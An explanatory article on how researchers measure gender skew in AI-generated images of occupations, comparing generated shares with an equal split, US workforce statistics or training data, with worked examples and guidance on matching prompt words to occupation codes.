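# Measuring gender skew in AI-generated images: comparing results with an equal split, workforce statistics or training data

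## What an audit of gender in generated images compares

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or the image generator inside ChatGPT, turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) notes that such models now supply illustrations for news, textbooks and advertisements. Many of those pictures show people at work. Researchers audit the models for gender skew by requesting many pictures of a nurse or an engineer, counting the women and men who appear, and comparing the proportions with a second set of proportions, called the reference distribution. Depending on the reference, the same hundred pictures can show too many women or too few.

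### Why a prompt leaves gender open

Text-to-image models are trained on enormous numbers of captioned images, most of them from the web, and learn which visual details tend to go with which words. Many of them, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt with a new seed gives a new picture. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a different design, an autoregressive image generator, which builds its output piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it. Both designs can produce many different pictures from one prompt, so an auditor needs a batch of images.

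A picture has to show details that a description can leave out. *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) notes that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information, such as the surface of a carpet or the position of a lamp. A model may repeat social stereotypes when it fills in these details. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) lists gender, hair colour, clothing colour and time of day among the attributes that a prompt can leave unspecified. The English word "nurse" has no gender, but most viewers will see a realistic picture of a nurse as a picture of a woman or a man. A gender-neutral prompt is one that does not state the gender of the person to be shown, so the gender in the image depends on the model's training.

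Models differ in which gender they show when a prompt doesn't specify one. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compared two early models using a prompt that asked only for a "person". About 70% of the people generated by OpenAI's DALL-E 2 looked like men, while 66% of the images from the first version of Stable Diffusion showed women. In March 2025, OpenAI published its own tests, which used prompts such as "a happy person" and "a doctor". For prompts about individuals, its new generator produced 79% men and 21% women, compared with 86% and 14% for the older DALL-E 3. Companies do not always publish such figures. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers a later model, reports how often the safety system stops forbidden images but gives no gender shares, so anyone who wants them has to generate images and count.

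### From prompt to share

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) audited four versions of Stable Diffusion. They chose 20 occupations and wrote five gender-neutral templates, including "a photo of a {occupation}" and "a headshot of a {occupation}". They ran every prompt with the same 20 seeds on each version, which produced 100 images per occupation per model and 8,000 in total. DeepFace, a face-analysis program, then labelled each image either man or woman. Gupta and Brown compared the percentages of men and women with an equal split and with US labour statistics.

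The label records perceived gender, which a classifier or a human viewer assigns from appearance. A generated person has no gender identity that the label could be checked against. In *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) list automated ways to assign the label, including face classifiers, models that answer questions about an image, and models that test whether an image fits "a photo of a woman" better than "a photo of a man". Other audits use human reviewers, as Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did to classify 2,800 images from DALL-E 3. All these methods produce some errors, and most audits allow only two gender categories.

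With the labels in hand the auditor computes the generated share, the proportion of usable images for a prompt that carry a given label. For women:

generated share of women = 100 × (usable images labelled "woman") ÷ (all usable images)

An image is unusable if, for instance, it contains no person. The share describes a whole batch of images, not a single one. It also applies only to the prompts and model tested. Gupta and Brown's figure for nurses combines results from five phrasings of the prompt, and a different set of phrasings could change it.

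The share of each gender also measures only who appears in the images, not how they are shown. Chakraborty and colleagues specified the gender in the prompt and generated a man and a woman in the same job from the same seed. Across the models they tested, the men tended to be shown working and the women posing for the camera. A model could therefore produce equal numbers of male and female engineers but show only the men working at machines, and auditors would need other measurements to detect that.

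### Three references

If 65% of generated images show one gender, an auditor needs a baseline to judge whether that share is skewed. Published audits mainly use three: an equal split, workforce statistics and the gender split in the training data.

The uniform reference gives every gender category the same share: 50/50 with two categories, a third each with three. It represents a model that favours no gender when the prompt mentions none. Some writers include this reference in their definition of bias. Wu and colleagues, for example, define one type of gender bias as the failure of gender-neutral prompts to give women and men equal probabilities. The reference can also be implicit in a score. OpenAI reports Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads, on a scale from 0, where everyone is in one class, to 1, where the distribution is uniform. In the same document, OpenAI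 says there is no single "correct" balance, but it names higher entropy as a key metric of progress, and entropy can only rise as the output moves towards an equal split.

The workforce reference is the gender make-up of the people who currently hold an occupation in one country, according to official labour or census statistics. Most audits take it from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), whose annual table *Employed people by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity* gives the percentage of women in several hundred occupations. In 2025, for example, 87.3% of the about 3.5 million registered nurses in the United States were women.

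Some audits use workforce figures only to check the direction of a skew. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) covered 67 occupations, and Midjourney depicted a woman for 11 of them when the prompt gave only the occupation's name. BLS publishes women's share of jobs for eight of the closest matching occupations, and in seven of those it is above 47.1%, women's share of all US employment. This kind of check can show that the images follow the labour market's divisions, but not how far they overshoot or undershoot them.

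The training-data reference is the gender make-up of the training images whose captions match the prompt. Comparing generated images with it separates skew that was already in the training data from skew that the model added. Suppose that 80% of the training images with "nurse" in the caption show women, but 90% of the generated nurses are women. The model has enlarged an existing imbalance, which is called bias amplification. The term is also used when the generated imbalance is larger than the one in the workforce, so it is ambiguous unless the reference is given. Outsiders can compute the training-data reference only when the training data are public. Early versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION, a family of open datasets of web images and captions, but Naik and Nushi pointed out in 2023 that researchers had no access to the data behind DALL-E 2 or Google's Imagen. The card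 for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes its data sources only in broad terms, such as publicly available information and material from partners.

### One occupation by hand

The oldest model Gupta and Brown tested, Stable Diffusion 1.5, dates from 2022. DeepFace labelled 65 of its 100 nurse images as women and 35 as men, so the generated share of women is 65%. The signed gap is this share minus the reference share of women, in percentage points. A negative gap means the model generated a smaller share of women than the reference.

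- Against the uniform reference: 65 − 50 = **+15 points**.
- Against the workforce reference, which Gupta and Brown put at 87% from BLS data for 2023: 65 − 87 = **−22 points**.

By the first calculation the model shows too many female nurses, and by the second too few. Both results are correct for the same images. The two gaps always differ by 37 points, whatever the images or labels, because the references differ by that amount (87 − 50). The gaps have opposite signs whenever the generated share of women is between 50% and 87%. That range includes Gupta and Brown's three later Stable Diffusion models, with 58% to 60% women among their nurses, and GPT-image-1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with 65%, though that last figure is based on only 20 images.

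Women make up 65% of the nurse images and 87% of the workforce. The absolute gap, which ignores the sign, is therefore 15 points from an equal split and 22 from the workforce, so the images are closer to an equal split. Gupta and Brown call the −22 an "amplification gap", but in the sense given above, the images reduce the imbalance among real nurses rather than amplify it.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced no women in 100 images of programmers, while Gupta and Brown's workforce figure is 22% women. Women are therefore underrepresented by both measures, with a gap of −50 against the uniform reference and −22 against the workforce. The workforce gap for nurses is also −22, so an auditor who looked only at that column would see the same result for both occupations, although most of the generated nurses are women and none of the programmers are.

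### What published methods compare with

Researchers have not settled on one reference. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 38 ways of measuring gender bias in generated images, drawn from 33 papers published between 2023 and 2025 at nine leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Ten of the 38 work without first labelling the gender of the people in the images, for example by comparing numerical representations of the images or counting how often a filter flags pictures of women and of men as unsafe. The other 28 first assign a gender to the people shown and then compute a disparity. Going by the catalogue's one-line descriptions, these 28 divide as follows.

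| What the method compares the generated shares with | Methods |
|---|---|
| A uniform distribution, by name | 5 |
| Each other (women against men) | 8 |
| No named reference; the score is a mean absolute deviation or an entropy | 4 |
| Real-world shares | 4 |
| Any target that the auditor sets | 2 |
| No named reference; the score is a distance between gender distributions | 2 |
| Something else, such as the gender that the prompt asked for | 3 |

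Thirteen of the 28 methods use an equal split. Five do so openly, and the other eight compare the share of women with the share of men, which are equal only when each is half. The four methods in the third row probably belong with them, which would bring the total to 17. Wu and colleagues describe mean absolute deviation, in this use, as a distance from "an unbiased distribution", and entropy is highest at an equal split. Only four methods use real-world shares, two accept any target, and no description mentions training data.

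These counts are rough because the catalogue describes each paper in a single line. An audit that makes two comparisons, such as Gupta and Brown's, would belong in two rows. The figure for real-world shares may be too low. Wu and colleagues name a 2023 paper on an association test called T2IAT among those that use BLS data, but the catalogue lists that paper only for its comparison of image representations. The equal split would still be the most common comparison after a few corrections of that kind.

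Three of the four methods that use real-world shares come from 2023, while all five that name a uniform distribution come from 2024 or 2025. This may be because most of those five papers, judging by their titles, propose ways to correct a model, which requires a target. An equal split is the easiest target to specify because it requires no statistics on any occupation.

Luna and colleagues decline to rank the methods. They ask auditors to record where people will use the images, what harm the auditors suspect, and why they chose their metric to look for it.

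## Choosing the reference to fit the question

If 65% of a model's nurse images show women, an auditor has to decide which question to answer before calling that too many or too few. The uniform reference tests whether the model treats the genders alike when the prompt specifies neither, the workforce reference tests whether it depicts an occupation as it is today, and the training-data reference tests whether it adds skew to what it learned.

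A correction can bring a model's images closer to one reference and move them further from another. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) modified Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a 2023 model, to show women and men about equally often. They generated 10,000 images per profession with each model, SDXL and the modified SDXL-Inc. The table compares their results for nurses and programmers with an equal split and with the workforce shares that Gupta and Brown used, which are 87% women for nurses and 22% for programmers.

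| Occupation | Model | Generated share of women | Gap from an equal split (points) | Gap from the workforce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | SDXL | 99.3% | +49.3 | +12.3 |
| Nurse | SDXL-Inc | 52.2% | +2.2 | −34.8 |
| Programmer | SDXL | 0.6% | −49.4 | −21.4 |
| Programmer | SDXL-Inc | 48.9% | −1.1 | +26.9 |

SDXL-Inc has almost no skew left relative to the uniform reference, but for both occupations it is further from the workforce reference than the original model, SDXL. This is because SDXL exaggerated the real imbalance, and SDXL-Inc reduces the imbalance by more than SDXL had added.

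### The case for an equal split

An equal split needs no statistics, so it is most useful when a prompt describes no real population. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found that image generators showed women less often than men for "competent person" but more often for "warm person" and plain "person". The pattern varied between platforms. No statistical office counts competent or warm people, so an auditor has no workforce share to use, and an equal split is the obvious baseline.

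Prompts that describe a role without naming it raise a milder form of the same problem, because an auditor has to decide which occupation the description means before finding a workforce share for it. In the Midjourney images behind *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI*, men appeared in 82.1% of pictures when the prompt named the occupation and in 65.7% when it described the role. An auditor can compare both figures directly with 50%.

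There is also a moral argument for using an equal split. Workforce shares partly result from rules and habits that kept women out of some jobs and men out of others. An auditor who scores models against those shares gives the best score to the model that reproduces them most closely, and so treats past exclusion as the standard. An equal split also fits the prompt better. The word "programmer" doesn't specify a gender, so a model that returns a man nearly every time has added information the user didn't give. AlDahoul and colleagues call equal representation "perhaps the most intuitive" target, although their method works with any other target.

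The main objection to an equal split is that it penalises accurate depiction. A model that showed women in 87% of its nurse images would match the American profession but still be 37 percentage points from an equal split. In a hospital's staffing report, a half-male set of ward pictures would mislead readers about who works there. Defenders of the equal split can reply that the gap is a description and not necessarily a judgement, but most readers will see a judgement in a score that improves as images become less realistic.

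The other objection to an equal split is that two halves leave out non-binary people. Adding a third equal category doesn't solve this, because each share then falls to 33.3%, and a model that shows half women and half men is 16.7 points too high on both. To match this reference, the model would have to make a third of its images look non-binary. That is far above the proportion of people who describe themselves that way, and non-binary people have no single look that a classifier could recognise. The workforce reference has the same problem, since BLS reports only women's share of each occupation. With either reference, an auditor who uses two categories should say that the audit cannot measure how often the model depicts non-binary people.

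### The case for the workforce

Pictures of people at work give viewers an impression of who does the work. An auditor can measure how inaccurate that impression is by comparing the pictures with workforce statistics. Because the statistics come from outside the audit, anyone can look them up and repeat the calculation, and a developer can't dismiss the baseline as the auditor's opinion.

Comparing images with workforce statistics can also catch errors that common stereotypes hide. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results showed White men. Only 44.3% of financial managers in the United States are men, though many people would guess that most are. An auditor using an equal split would not have noticed that the model had reversed the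 real majority.

Another experiment by the same researchers offers some support for valuing accuracy in general. People watched moving dots and estimated what percentage were moving to the right. After they worked with an algorithm that always gave the correct figure, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After working with one that overstated the figure, people began to overstate it too. Unlike the dot task, a prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" has no correct answer, so the result shows only that people learn from both accurate and biased output.

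Critics of the workforce reference answer that images can match a skewed workforce and still reinforce the skew. They argue that images shape ideas about who belongs in a job, those ideas influence which careers people consider, and career choices produce the next workforce, so a model that reproduces today's shares would help to preserve them. AlDahoul and colleagues cite earlier research for the influence on career choices, including work suggesting that girls who see women in science and engineering become more interested in those fields. A defender of the workforce reference can reply that a matching set of images shows viewers nothing they wouldn't see by visiting workplaces. On this view, people who want images to change the workforce should argue for that goal directly rather than call an accurate picture biased.

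Official figures also don't always describe the thing in the prompt. For prompts such as "a person suspected of a crime", *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) rejects arrest records as a target because they partly reflect how the police work, and uses an equal split instead. Occupations raise a milder version of this problem. Gender shares differ between countries and years, and a word such as "scientist" may cover several jobs with very different shares.

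### How images affect viewers

The claim that images help preserve a skew depends on whether they change what viewers believe. AlDahoul and colleagues tested this in survey experiments whose plans they registered in advance. They recruited native English speakers living in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In the study on gender, each participant saw six images of accountants, mathematical scientists or tailors. Some saw six men generated by SDXL, while others saw three women and three men generated by SDXL-Inc. Participants then estimated what percentage of people in that profession in the United States are men. A separate group of 135 people answered the same question without seeing images.

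Participants who saw the six men gave higher estimates of the male share than the group that saw no images, and those who saw the mixed set gave lower ones. Whether participants believed that the images came from an AI system or from an artist made no significant difference. AlDahoul and colleagues had calculated that 135 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, half a standard deviation. Their preprint shows the answers as box plots with significance levels but doesn't give effect sizes or the total number of participants, so the size of the shift is hard to judge. They published the work in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

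The design limits what we can conclude about references from the result. AlDahoul and colleagues count a lower estimate of the male share as less biased, but they do not compare the estimates with the true shares, so the mixed images may have brought participants closer to the facts or taken them further away. The experiment shows that six men and an even mix affect viewers differently. The dispute over the uniform and workforce references is about an even mix and a realistic one, and no participant saw a set that matched the workforce.

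Glickman and Sharot ran a separate experiment with 100 people. In each round, participants saw six real faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, while a control group looked at abstract fractal patterns. Both groups then repeated the task. The group that had seen the generated managers chose White men 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% afterwards. In the control group, the share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the two groups' changes was 0.46 standard deviations, a little below the usual threshold for a medium effect. The researchers replicated the finding in a follow-up experiment.

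The images varied in race as well as gender, so the result is not about gender alone. As a rough measure of the gender effect, the three groups of men together received 53.7% of choices before the generated images and 58.4% after, compared with 49.2% and 47.8% in the control group. The whole rise came from White men; the shares for Asian and Black men fell slightly. Glickman and Sharot measured choices soon after exposure and say further research is needed on how long the effect lasts.

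More recent experiments also support this. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) reports five preregistered experiments with 2,994 US adults. People made fewer biased choices when the AI content they saw was less stereotypical, but awareness of the problem did not stop them from choosing stereotypes that seemed harmless. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) provides related evidence from text. Students wrote essays recommending a career for a person described in a short biography. When they had help from a deliberately biased chatbot, 71.4% of the essays recommended a job that fitted the stereotype for the person's gender, compared with 39.0% with a neutral chatbot and 45.0% in a control group.

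The experiments make it credible that stereotyped output can shift people's estimates and choices, at least briefly, which is the first step in the critics' argument. They give an auditor good reason to worry about a model that exaggerates a real imbalance, but less reason to prefer an equal split to a realistic one, because none of them compared the two.

### Skew that the model adds

Comparing generated images with the training data helps developers decide where to intervene. If the two are equally skewed, the developer needs to change the data or correct for it. If the generated images are more skewed, the model or the way it generates images has added to the skew, and a more balanced dataset may not be enough.

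In AlDahoul and colleagues' study, for example, 65% of SDXL's images for the prompt "a photo of a person" showed men. Women and men were equally common in a sample of 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the dataset they name as SDXL's training data. The gap for women is therefore −15 points against both the uniform reference and this training sample, but it means something different in each case. Against the uniform reference, it shows that SDXL produces more images of men than of women for this prompt. Against the training sample, it suggests that the skew was not simply inherited from the data, although the sample covers faces in general and not just images captioned "person".

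The training data are a poor standard for how a model should behave. Nobody chose the gender shares in a large set of web images for their accuracy or fairness. If 2% of the training images of programmers showed women, a model that produced 2% women would have a gap of zero while showing almost no women. Developers could also use a small gap to blame the data for the skew, even though they chose the data.

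### Prompts with a factual answer

None of the three references is suitable when a prompt refers to particular people. For example, the crew of Apollo 11 were three men, so an image that shows women in the crew is wrong, whatever the share of women among astronauts today.

In February 2024 Google's Gemini became the best-known example of this kind of error. Users who asked for historical figures got images of people whose race or gender contradicted the historical record, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had to leave Gemini out of its tests for that reason. The paper studies a likely source of such errors, diversity instructions, which are phrases added to a prompt to make a model show a wider range of people.

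Their benchmark, DoFaiR, contains 756 entries, 156 of them about gender. Each entry names a historical event and a group of people who took part in it. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events, then used Wikipedia passages to label which genders took part and which was in the majority. Two people checked 30 of the gender entries. They agreed with every label for who took part and, on average, with 88% of the labels for the majority.

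To test an image model, Wan and colleagues ask it for the faces of representative members of the group, and a classifier labels each face. One of their scores, involved-demographic accuracy, is the proportion of gender categories that an image correctly shows as present or absent. A picture of the Apollo 11 crew with two men and a woman would score 50%, because it correctly includes men but wrongly includes women. Another score checks only whether the majority gender is correct, so the same picture would pass.

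Wan and colleagues then added a sentence saying that anyone can belong to the group in question, regardless of gender. This lowered the involved-gender accuracy of DALL-E 3 (2023) from 78.4% to 69.7%, but its majority-gender accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.3%. The instruction seems mostly to have added a few people of a gender absent from the event, without changing which gender was in the majority. The involved-gender accuracy of Stable Diffusion 2.0 (2022) started lower, at 71.8%, and fell by only about one point.

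Diversity instructions need not reduce accuracy. Wan and colleagues also had a language model look up who took part in the event and add the facts to the prompt. With the same diversity instruction, DALL-E 3 then reached 79.3% accuracy, slightly higher than without the instruction.

Auditors should separate prompts about known people and events from open-ended prompts before they compute any gap. A model that put women in half of its historical scenes would match an equal split but get many of the scenes wrong. For prompts about known people and events, auditors should compare the images with the historical record and report an error rate.

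### Declaring the target

People can look at the same facts and still disagree about what a model should show for open prompts. Nizam and Davis leave that question open and propose that whoever runs the system should state a target distribution in advance. An audit would then measure how closely the images follow it. The target might be an equal split, a country's official figures or a distribution the user makes up.

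Their system works in four steps:

1. The user chooses a type of target. If the choice is real-world statistics, a language model supplies the shares, with sources and a confidence score.
2. If the language model has no reliable figures, as with "a happy person", the system falls back on an equal split unless the user has set another default.
3. The system rewrites the prompt into a version for each group and divides the images between the versions in proportion to the target. With a budget of 50 images, a group with a target of 20% gets 10.
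4. A classifier labels the finished images, and the system compares the observed shares with the declared ones.

The comparison uses what Nizam and Davis call the alignment error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each group's observed share and its target share. Women appear in 65% of the nurse images, so the error is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 if the declared target is an equal split, and 0.22² + 0.22² = 0.097 if it is the workforce share of 87%.

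Nizam and Davis tested the method on skin tone and illustrated gender only with example pictures. On their main model, a variant of Stable Diffusion, declaring an equal split between light, medium and dark skin as the target cut the average error from 0.129 to 0.030. Two earlier methods for diversifying images raised the error to 0.378 and 0.335 because they produced far too many people with dark skin. Without a stated target, a developer might have considered those results a success.

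They could not compute the error for targets taken from occupational statistics, because the statistics use racial categories and the classifier measured skin tone. They therefore report only the direction of change. Gender audits with two categories avoid this mismatch, because workforce tables and classifiers both divide people into women and men.

Declaring the target in advance would also make it harder to choose a flattering reference afterwards. With the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images described earlier, a developer who could pick freely would compare nurses with an equal split, which gives a gap of 15 points instead of 22, and programmers with the workforce, which gives a gap of 22 points instead of 50. The report would be misleading even though each figure was correct.

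A close match shows only that the system did what its operator asked. An operator could declare a target of 100% men and hit it exactly. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that people could use the method to exclude groups, and that a language model may supply wrong statistics. Readers of the audit therefore have to judge the target separately, which they can at least do when the operator has stated it.

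It is also unclear whose target to use. De Simone, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2023) argue in *DIFFUSIONWORLDVIEWER* that tools which enforce gender parity across occupations do not reflect the variety of views that people may want an image to represent. They built an interface that shows users the gender, race and age distributions of a batch of images and lets them adjust those distributions. Many of the 18 people who tried it had a specific picture in mind before they began. A study of that size can show that users want different things, but not how many would choose an equal split, the workforce or something else. An auditor who defends a reference by saying that users want it would need a much larger survey.

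### Matching the measure to the setting

Luna and colleagues start with the setting in which people will use the images. They borrow the risk levels of the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their intended use, and apply them to three settings. Images for police investigations are high-risk, images for public communication in media and health are limited-risk, and educational and creative images are minimal-risk. People could use the same image model in all three, so the same skew can matter a great deal in one setting and little in another.

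Luna and colleagues list possible harms in each of three settings, along with measures that could detect them. In police work, a neutral prompt might produce a stereotyped suspect or victim and influence an investigation. They suggest measuring the difference between the shares of women and men, or the distance from a chosen target. If the concern is that the images degrade women, they suggest checking how often a filter flags pictures as sexual, which requires no reference distribution. In their overview, they mention a comparison with real-world shares only for educational and creative images.

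They call the auditor's record of these decisions a THUMB card (short for Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias). Filling it in does not settle whether to use an equal split or the workforce as the reference, but it can narrow the choice. Suppose a publisher needs pictures of engineers for two books. The first is a careers guide for schoolchildren, where the suspected harm is that girls will conclude engineering is not for them. The viewer experiments give this concern some support, and an equal split is a reasonable reference. The second is a textbook on the labour market, where the harm would be a false impression of who holds the jobs, so the workforce is the better reference.

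| Purpose of the audit | Reference | What a gap of zero would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the model favours a gender when the prompt names none | Uniform | Whether the images resemble the real occupation |
| Audit prompts with no real population, such as "a competent person" | Uniform | How the images portray the women and men in them |
| Check whether images depict an occupation as it is in a given country and year | Workforce | Whether the images help to preserve an existing imbalance |
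| Check whether the model exaggerates a real imbalance | Workforce | Whether the skew came from the data or from the model |
| Find out whether the model added skew to its training data | Training data | Whether the training data were themselves skewed |
| Choose images meant to broaden ideas about who can do a job | Uniform, or a declared target | Whether the images change anyone's plans |
| Check whether a developer or user achieved a stated aim | Declared target | Whether the aim was a good one |
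| Audit images of particular people or historical events | The historical record | Whether the model is skewed on open prompts |

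## Building a reference from workforce statistics

An auditor who chooses the workforce reference needs to know the share of women in each occupation. This means picking a statistical source, a country and a year, then deciding which official category matches the word in the prompt. For "nurse", these decisions hardly matter, because the BLS figures for 2023 and 2025 are almost the same. For "cleaner", the choice of category alone can change the reference by 60 percentage points.

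### Source, country and year

For the United States, the usual source is the annual BLS table, Table 11 of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households. For other countries, auditors can use ILOSTAT, the database of the International Labour Organization (ILO), or Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Both collect figures from many countries under a common classification, which makes countries easier to compare, but much of the comparable data covers only broad groups. Doctors and nurses both count as "health professionals", so a figure for that group can't serve as a reference for either. A national statistical office or census often has finer categories, although many countries hold a census only once every ten years.

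The workforce statistics should come from the country that the audit makes a claim about. A prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" doesn't name a country, so an audit that uses American figures can show only how the images compare with the American workforce.

For a current model, the latest full year is the natural choice. The share of women in large occupations usually changes slowly. Gupta and Brown's 2023 figures for construction labourers, receptionists and hairdressers are all within one percentage point of those for 2025. The share can change more in smaller occupations, such as firefighters, where it is 8% in Gupta and Brown's figures and 5.1% in those for 2025. The federal government shutdown stopped data collection in October 2025, so that year's figures are averages of eleven months, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years.

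### Matching a prompt word to an occupation code

The US government sorts jobs with the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which gives each occupation a code and a title. Prompts use everyday words, and one word can cover several codes. For each of six common prompt words, the table below shows the matching categories with the lowest and highest shares of women in Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025.

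| Prompt word | Lowest share of women | Highest share of women | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | Cleaners of vehicles and equipment, 20.7% | Maids and housekeeping cleaners, 86.4% | 65.7 |
| Teacher | Postsecondary teachers, 52.3% | Preschool and kindergarten teachers, 97.1% | 44.8 |
| Driver | Truck drivers and driver/sales workers, 7.7% | School bus drivers, 51.8% | 44.1 |
| Scientist | Chemists and materials scientists, 31.1% | Psychologists outside clinics and schools, 71.3% | 40.2 |
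| Doctor | Surgeons, 25.9% | Other physicians, 41.7% | 15.8 |
| Engineer | Electrical and electronics engineers, 10.1% | Chemical engineers, 24.9% | 14.8 |

Gupta and Brown had to settle three awkward cases. The first was "cleaner". They considered two categories: janitors and building cleaners, whom they put at about 29% women, and maids and housekeeping cleaners, at about 89%. They used a blend of 46%. Suppose that a model shows women in 15% of its cleaner images, which is within the range of 8% to 20% that they found for four versions of Stable Diffusion. The signed gap could then be any of these:

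- Against janitors: 15 − 29 = **−14 points**.
- Against the blend: 15 − 46 = **−31 points**.
- Against housekeepers: 15 − 89 = **−74 points**.

The model shows too few women whichever category the auditor picks, but the largest gap is more than five times the smallest. With a less skewed model, the choice of category could even determine whether women appear overrepresented or underrepresented. If half of the generated cleaners were women, their share would be 21 points higher than among janitors and 39 points lower than among housekeepers.

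"Scientist" is harder to match to an occupation code because the word covers dozens of fields. Gupta and Brown used code 19-0000, the major group for life, physical and social science occupations, and took 48% women as the reference. They note that women make up about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists. Their four models showed women in 1% to 18% of scientist images, which is 30 to 47 points below the group reference. Against physicists alone, the models would be 2 to 19 points below. Gupta and Brown say the ambiguity does not change the direction of their findings, and all four models do stay below the reference for physicists, but a gap of 2 points is too small to mean anything with 100 images per model.

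The major group also includes many people whom few would call scientists. In the 2025 table, about 570,000 of its 1.86 million workers are technicians or research assistants. An auditor could leave them out and average the remaining categories. Weighted by number of workers, the five categories of life and physical scientists with a published share of women average about 44% women, compared with 49.4% for the whole group.

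"Babysitter" has no occupation code. Gupta and Brown used childcare workers, 94% of whom were women in their data (93.2% in 2025). The match is loose, since the category includes nursery staff and the survey covers only workers aged 16 and over, which excludes many teenage babysitters. This probably matters little here, because the other obvious candidate, preschool and kindergarten teachers, is also more than 90% female, so using it would change the gap by only a few points.

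Another problem is that some official titles contain gendered words, which an auditor may carry over into prompts. A table on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, matches BLS categories to short prompt words. It lists both "waiter" and "waitress" for a single category, in which 68.2% of the workers are women. An auditor who used "waiter" would be comparing images generated from a word that suggests a man with statistics on everyone who waits tables. "Server" would be a better prompt, although a model might draw a computer instead of a person.

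An auditor can avoid part of the matching problem by starting from the official list and writing prompts to fit it. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) took all 575 occupations on a BLS list and used a language model to turn each into a phrase of the form "a person working as...", so every prompt had a known category. The method still loses some precision because they shortened titles that were too detailed for a prompt. It also doesn't show what users get when they type "cleaner".

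When a word could match several occupation codes, it is safer to write down the chosen code before generating any images, and to list the rejected codes with their gender shares. An auditor who chooses after seeing the images also knows the gender shares in them, and can pick the code that gives the preferred gap. The choice may still look reasonable. If the generated cleaners push carts down hotel corridors, for example, housekeepers seem the right comparison.

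### Averaging over several codes

When several categories fit a word equally well, an auditor can average them. *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) did this for a benchmark of 23 occupations. The benchmark tests models that match or describe photographs, not image generators, but it needed the same kind of reference. *VISOGENDER* matches each occupation either to one BLS category or to the mean of all the relevant ones, and reports the standard deviation wherever it uses a mean. It also includes the full mapping. The figures are for 2022, except those for medical specialists, which are for 2020.

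A plain mean gives every category the same weight, however many people work in it. If the reference is meant to describe everyone the word covers, larger categories should count for more. With two categories:

reference share = (workers₁ × share₁ + workers₂ × share₂) ÷ (workers₁ + workers₂)

In 2025 the United States had 2,341,000 janitors and building cleaners, 36.2% of them women, and 1,392,000 maids and housekeeping cleaners, 86.4% of them women. Weighted by employment, the combined share of women is (2,341 × 36.2 + 1,392 × 86.4) ÷ 3,733, or 54.9%, while the plain mean of the two shares is 61.3%. If women made up 15% of the people in a model's images, the result would be 40 points below the weighted share and 46 points below the plain mean.

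Gupta and Brown describe their 46% as a weighted average but do not give the weights. To get 46% from 29% and 89%, housekeepers would have to be 28% of the combined workforce, and in the 2025 figures they are 37%. The difference may come partly from the year and partly from the source, because surveys give different counts of how many people do a job. The page *Maids & housekeeping cleaners* on Data USA, a site that repackages public data, gives a workforce of 957,000 in 2024, far below the official figure for 2025, but a similar share of women (84.5%). Using these two numbers for housekeepers in the formula above lowers the blend from 55% to 50%. A real audit should not mix sources like this, but the example shows why a blended reference should be published with its weights.

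The spread that Hall and colleagues report is a useful warning about relying on averages. An average loses little information when the categories are close together, as with most kinds of engineer. But the two cleaning jobs are 50 points apart, and their average describes neither. With so few categories, the lowest and highest shares are easier to read than a standard deviation, and an auditor can report the gap from each. For the model with 15% women, the gap would be −21 to −71 points on the 2025 figures. Such a wide range is awkward to summarise, but it shows how much the result depends on which job "cleaner" is taken to mean.

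### Occupations and prompts without a figure

Girrbach and colleagues found a published share of women for only 365 of their 575 occupations, mainly because BLS prints a dash instead of a percentage when an occupation has fewer than 50,000 workers. The survey reaches too few of those workers for a reliable estimate.

Some of the missing occupations are small but familiar, the kind that auditors like to test. The 2025 table has no share for actors, athletes, economists, fashion designers, optometrists or physicists. Florists miss the threshold by about a thousand workers. Gupta and Brown report that women made up 65% of florists in 2023 and about 20% of physicists, but an auditor could not update either number from the 2025 table.

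An auditor can fill such a gap with a broader category, an earlier year or another source, or drop the occupation. A broader category brings back the problem of "scientist". Dropping occupations biases the audit towards large ones, so the results may not hold for small occupations. Readers need to know how many prompts had a direct figure, a substitute or no figure.

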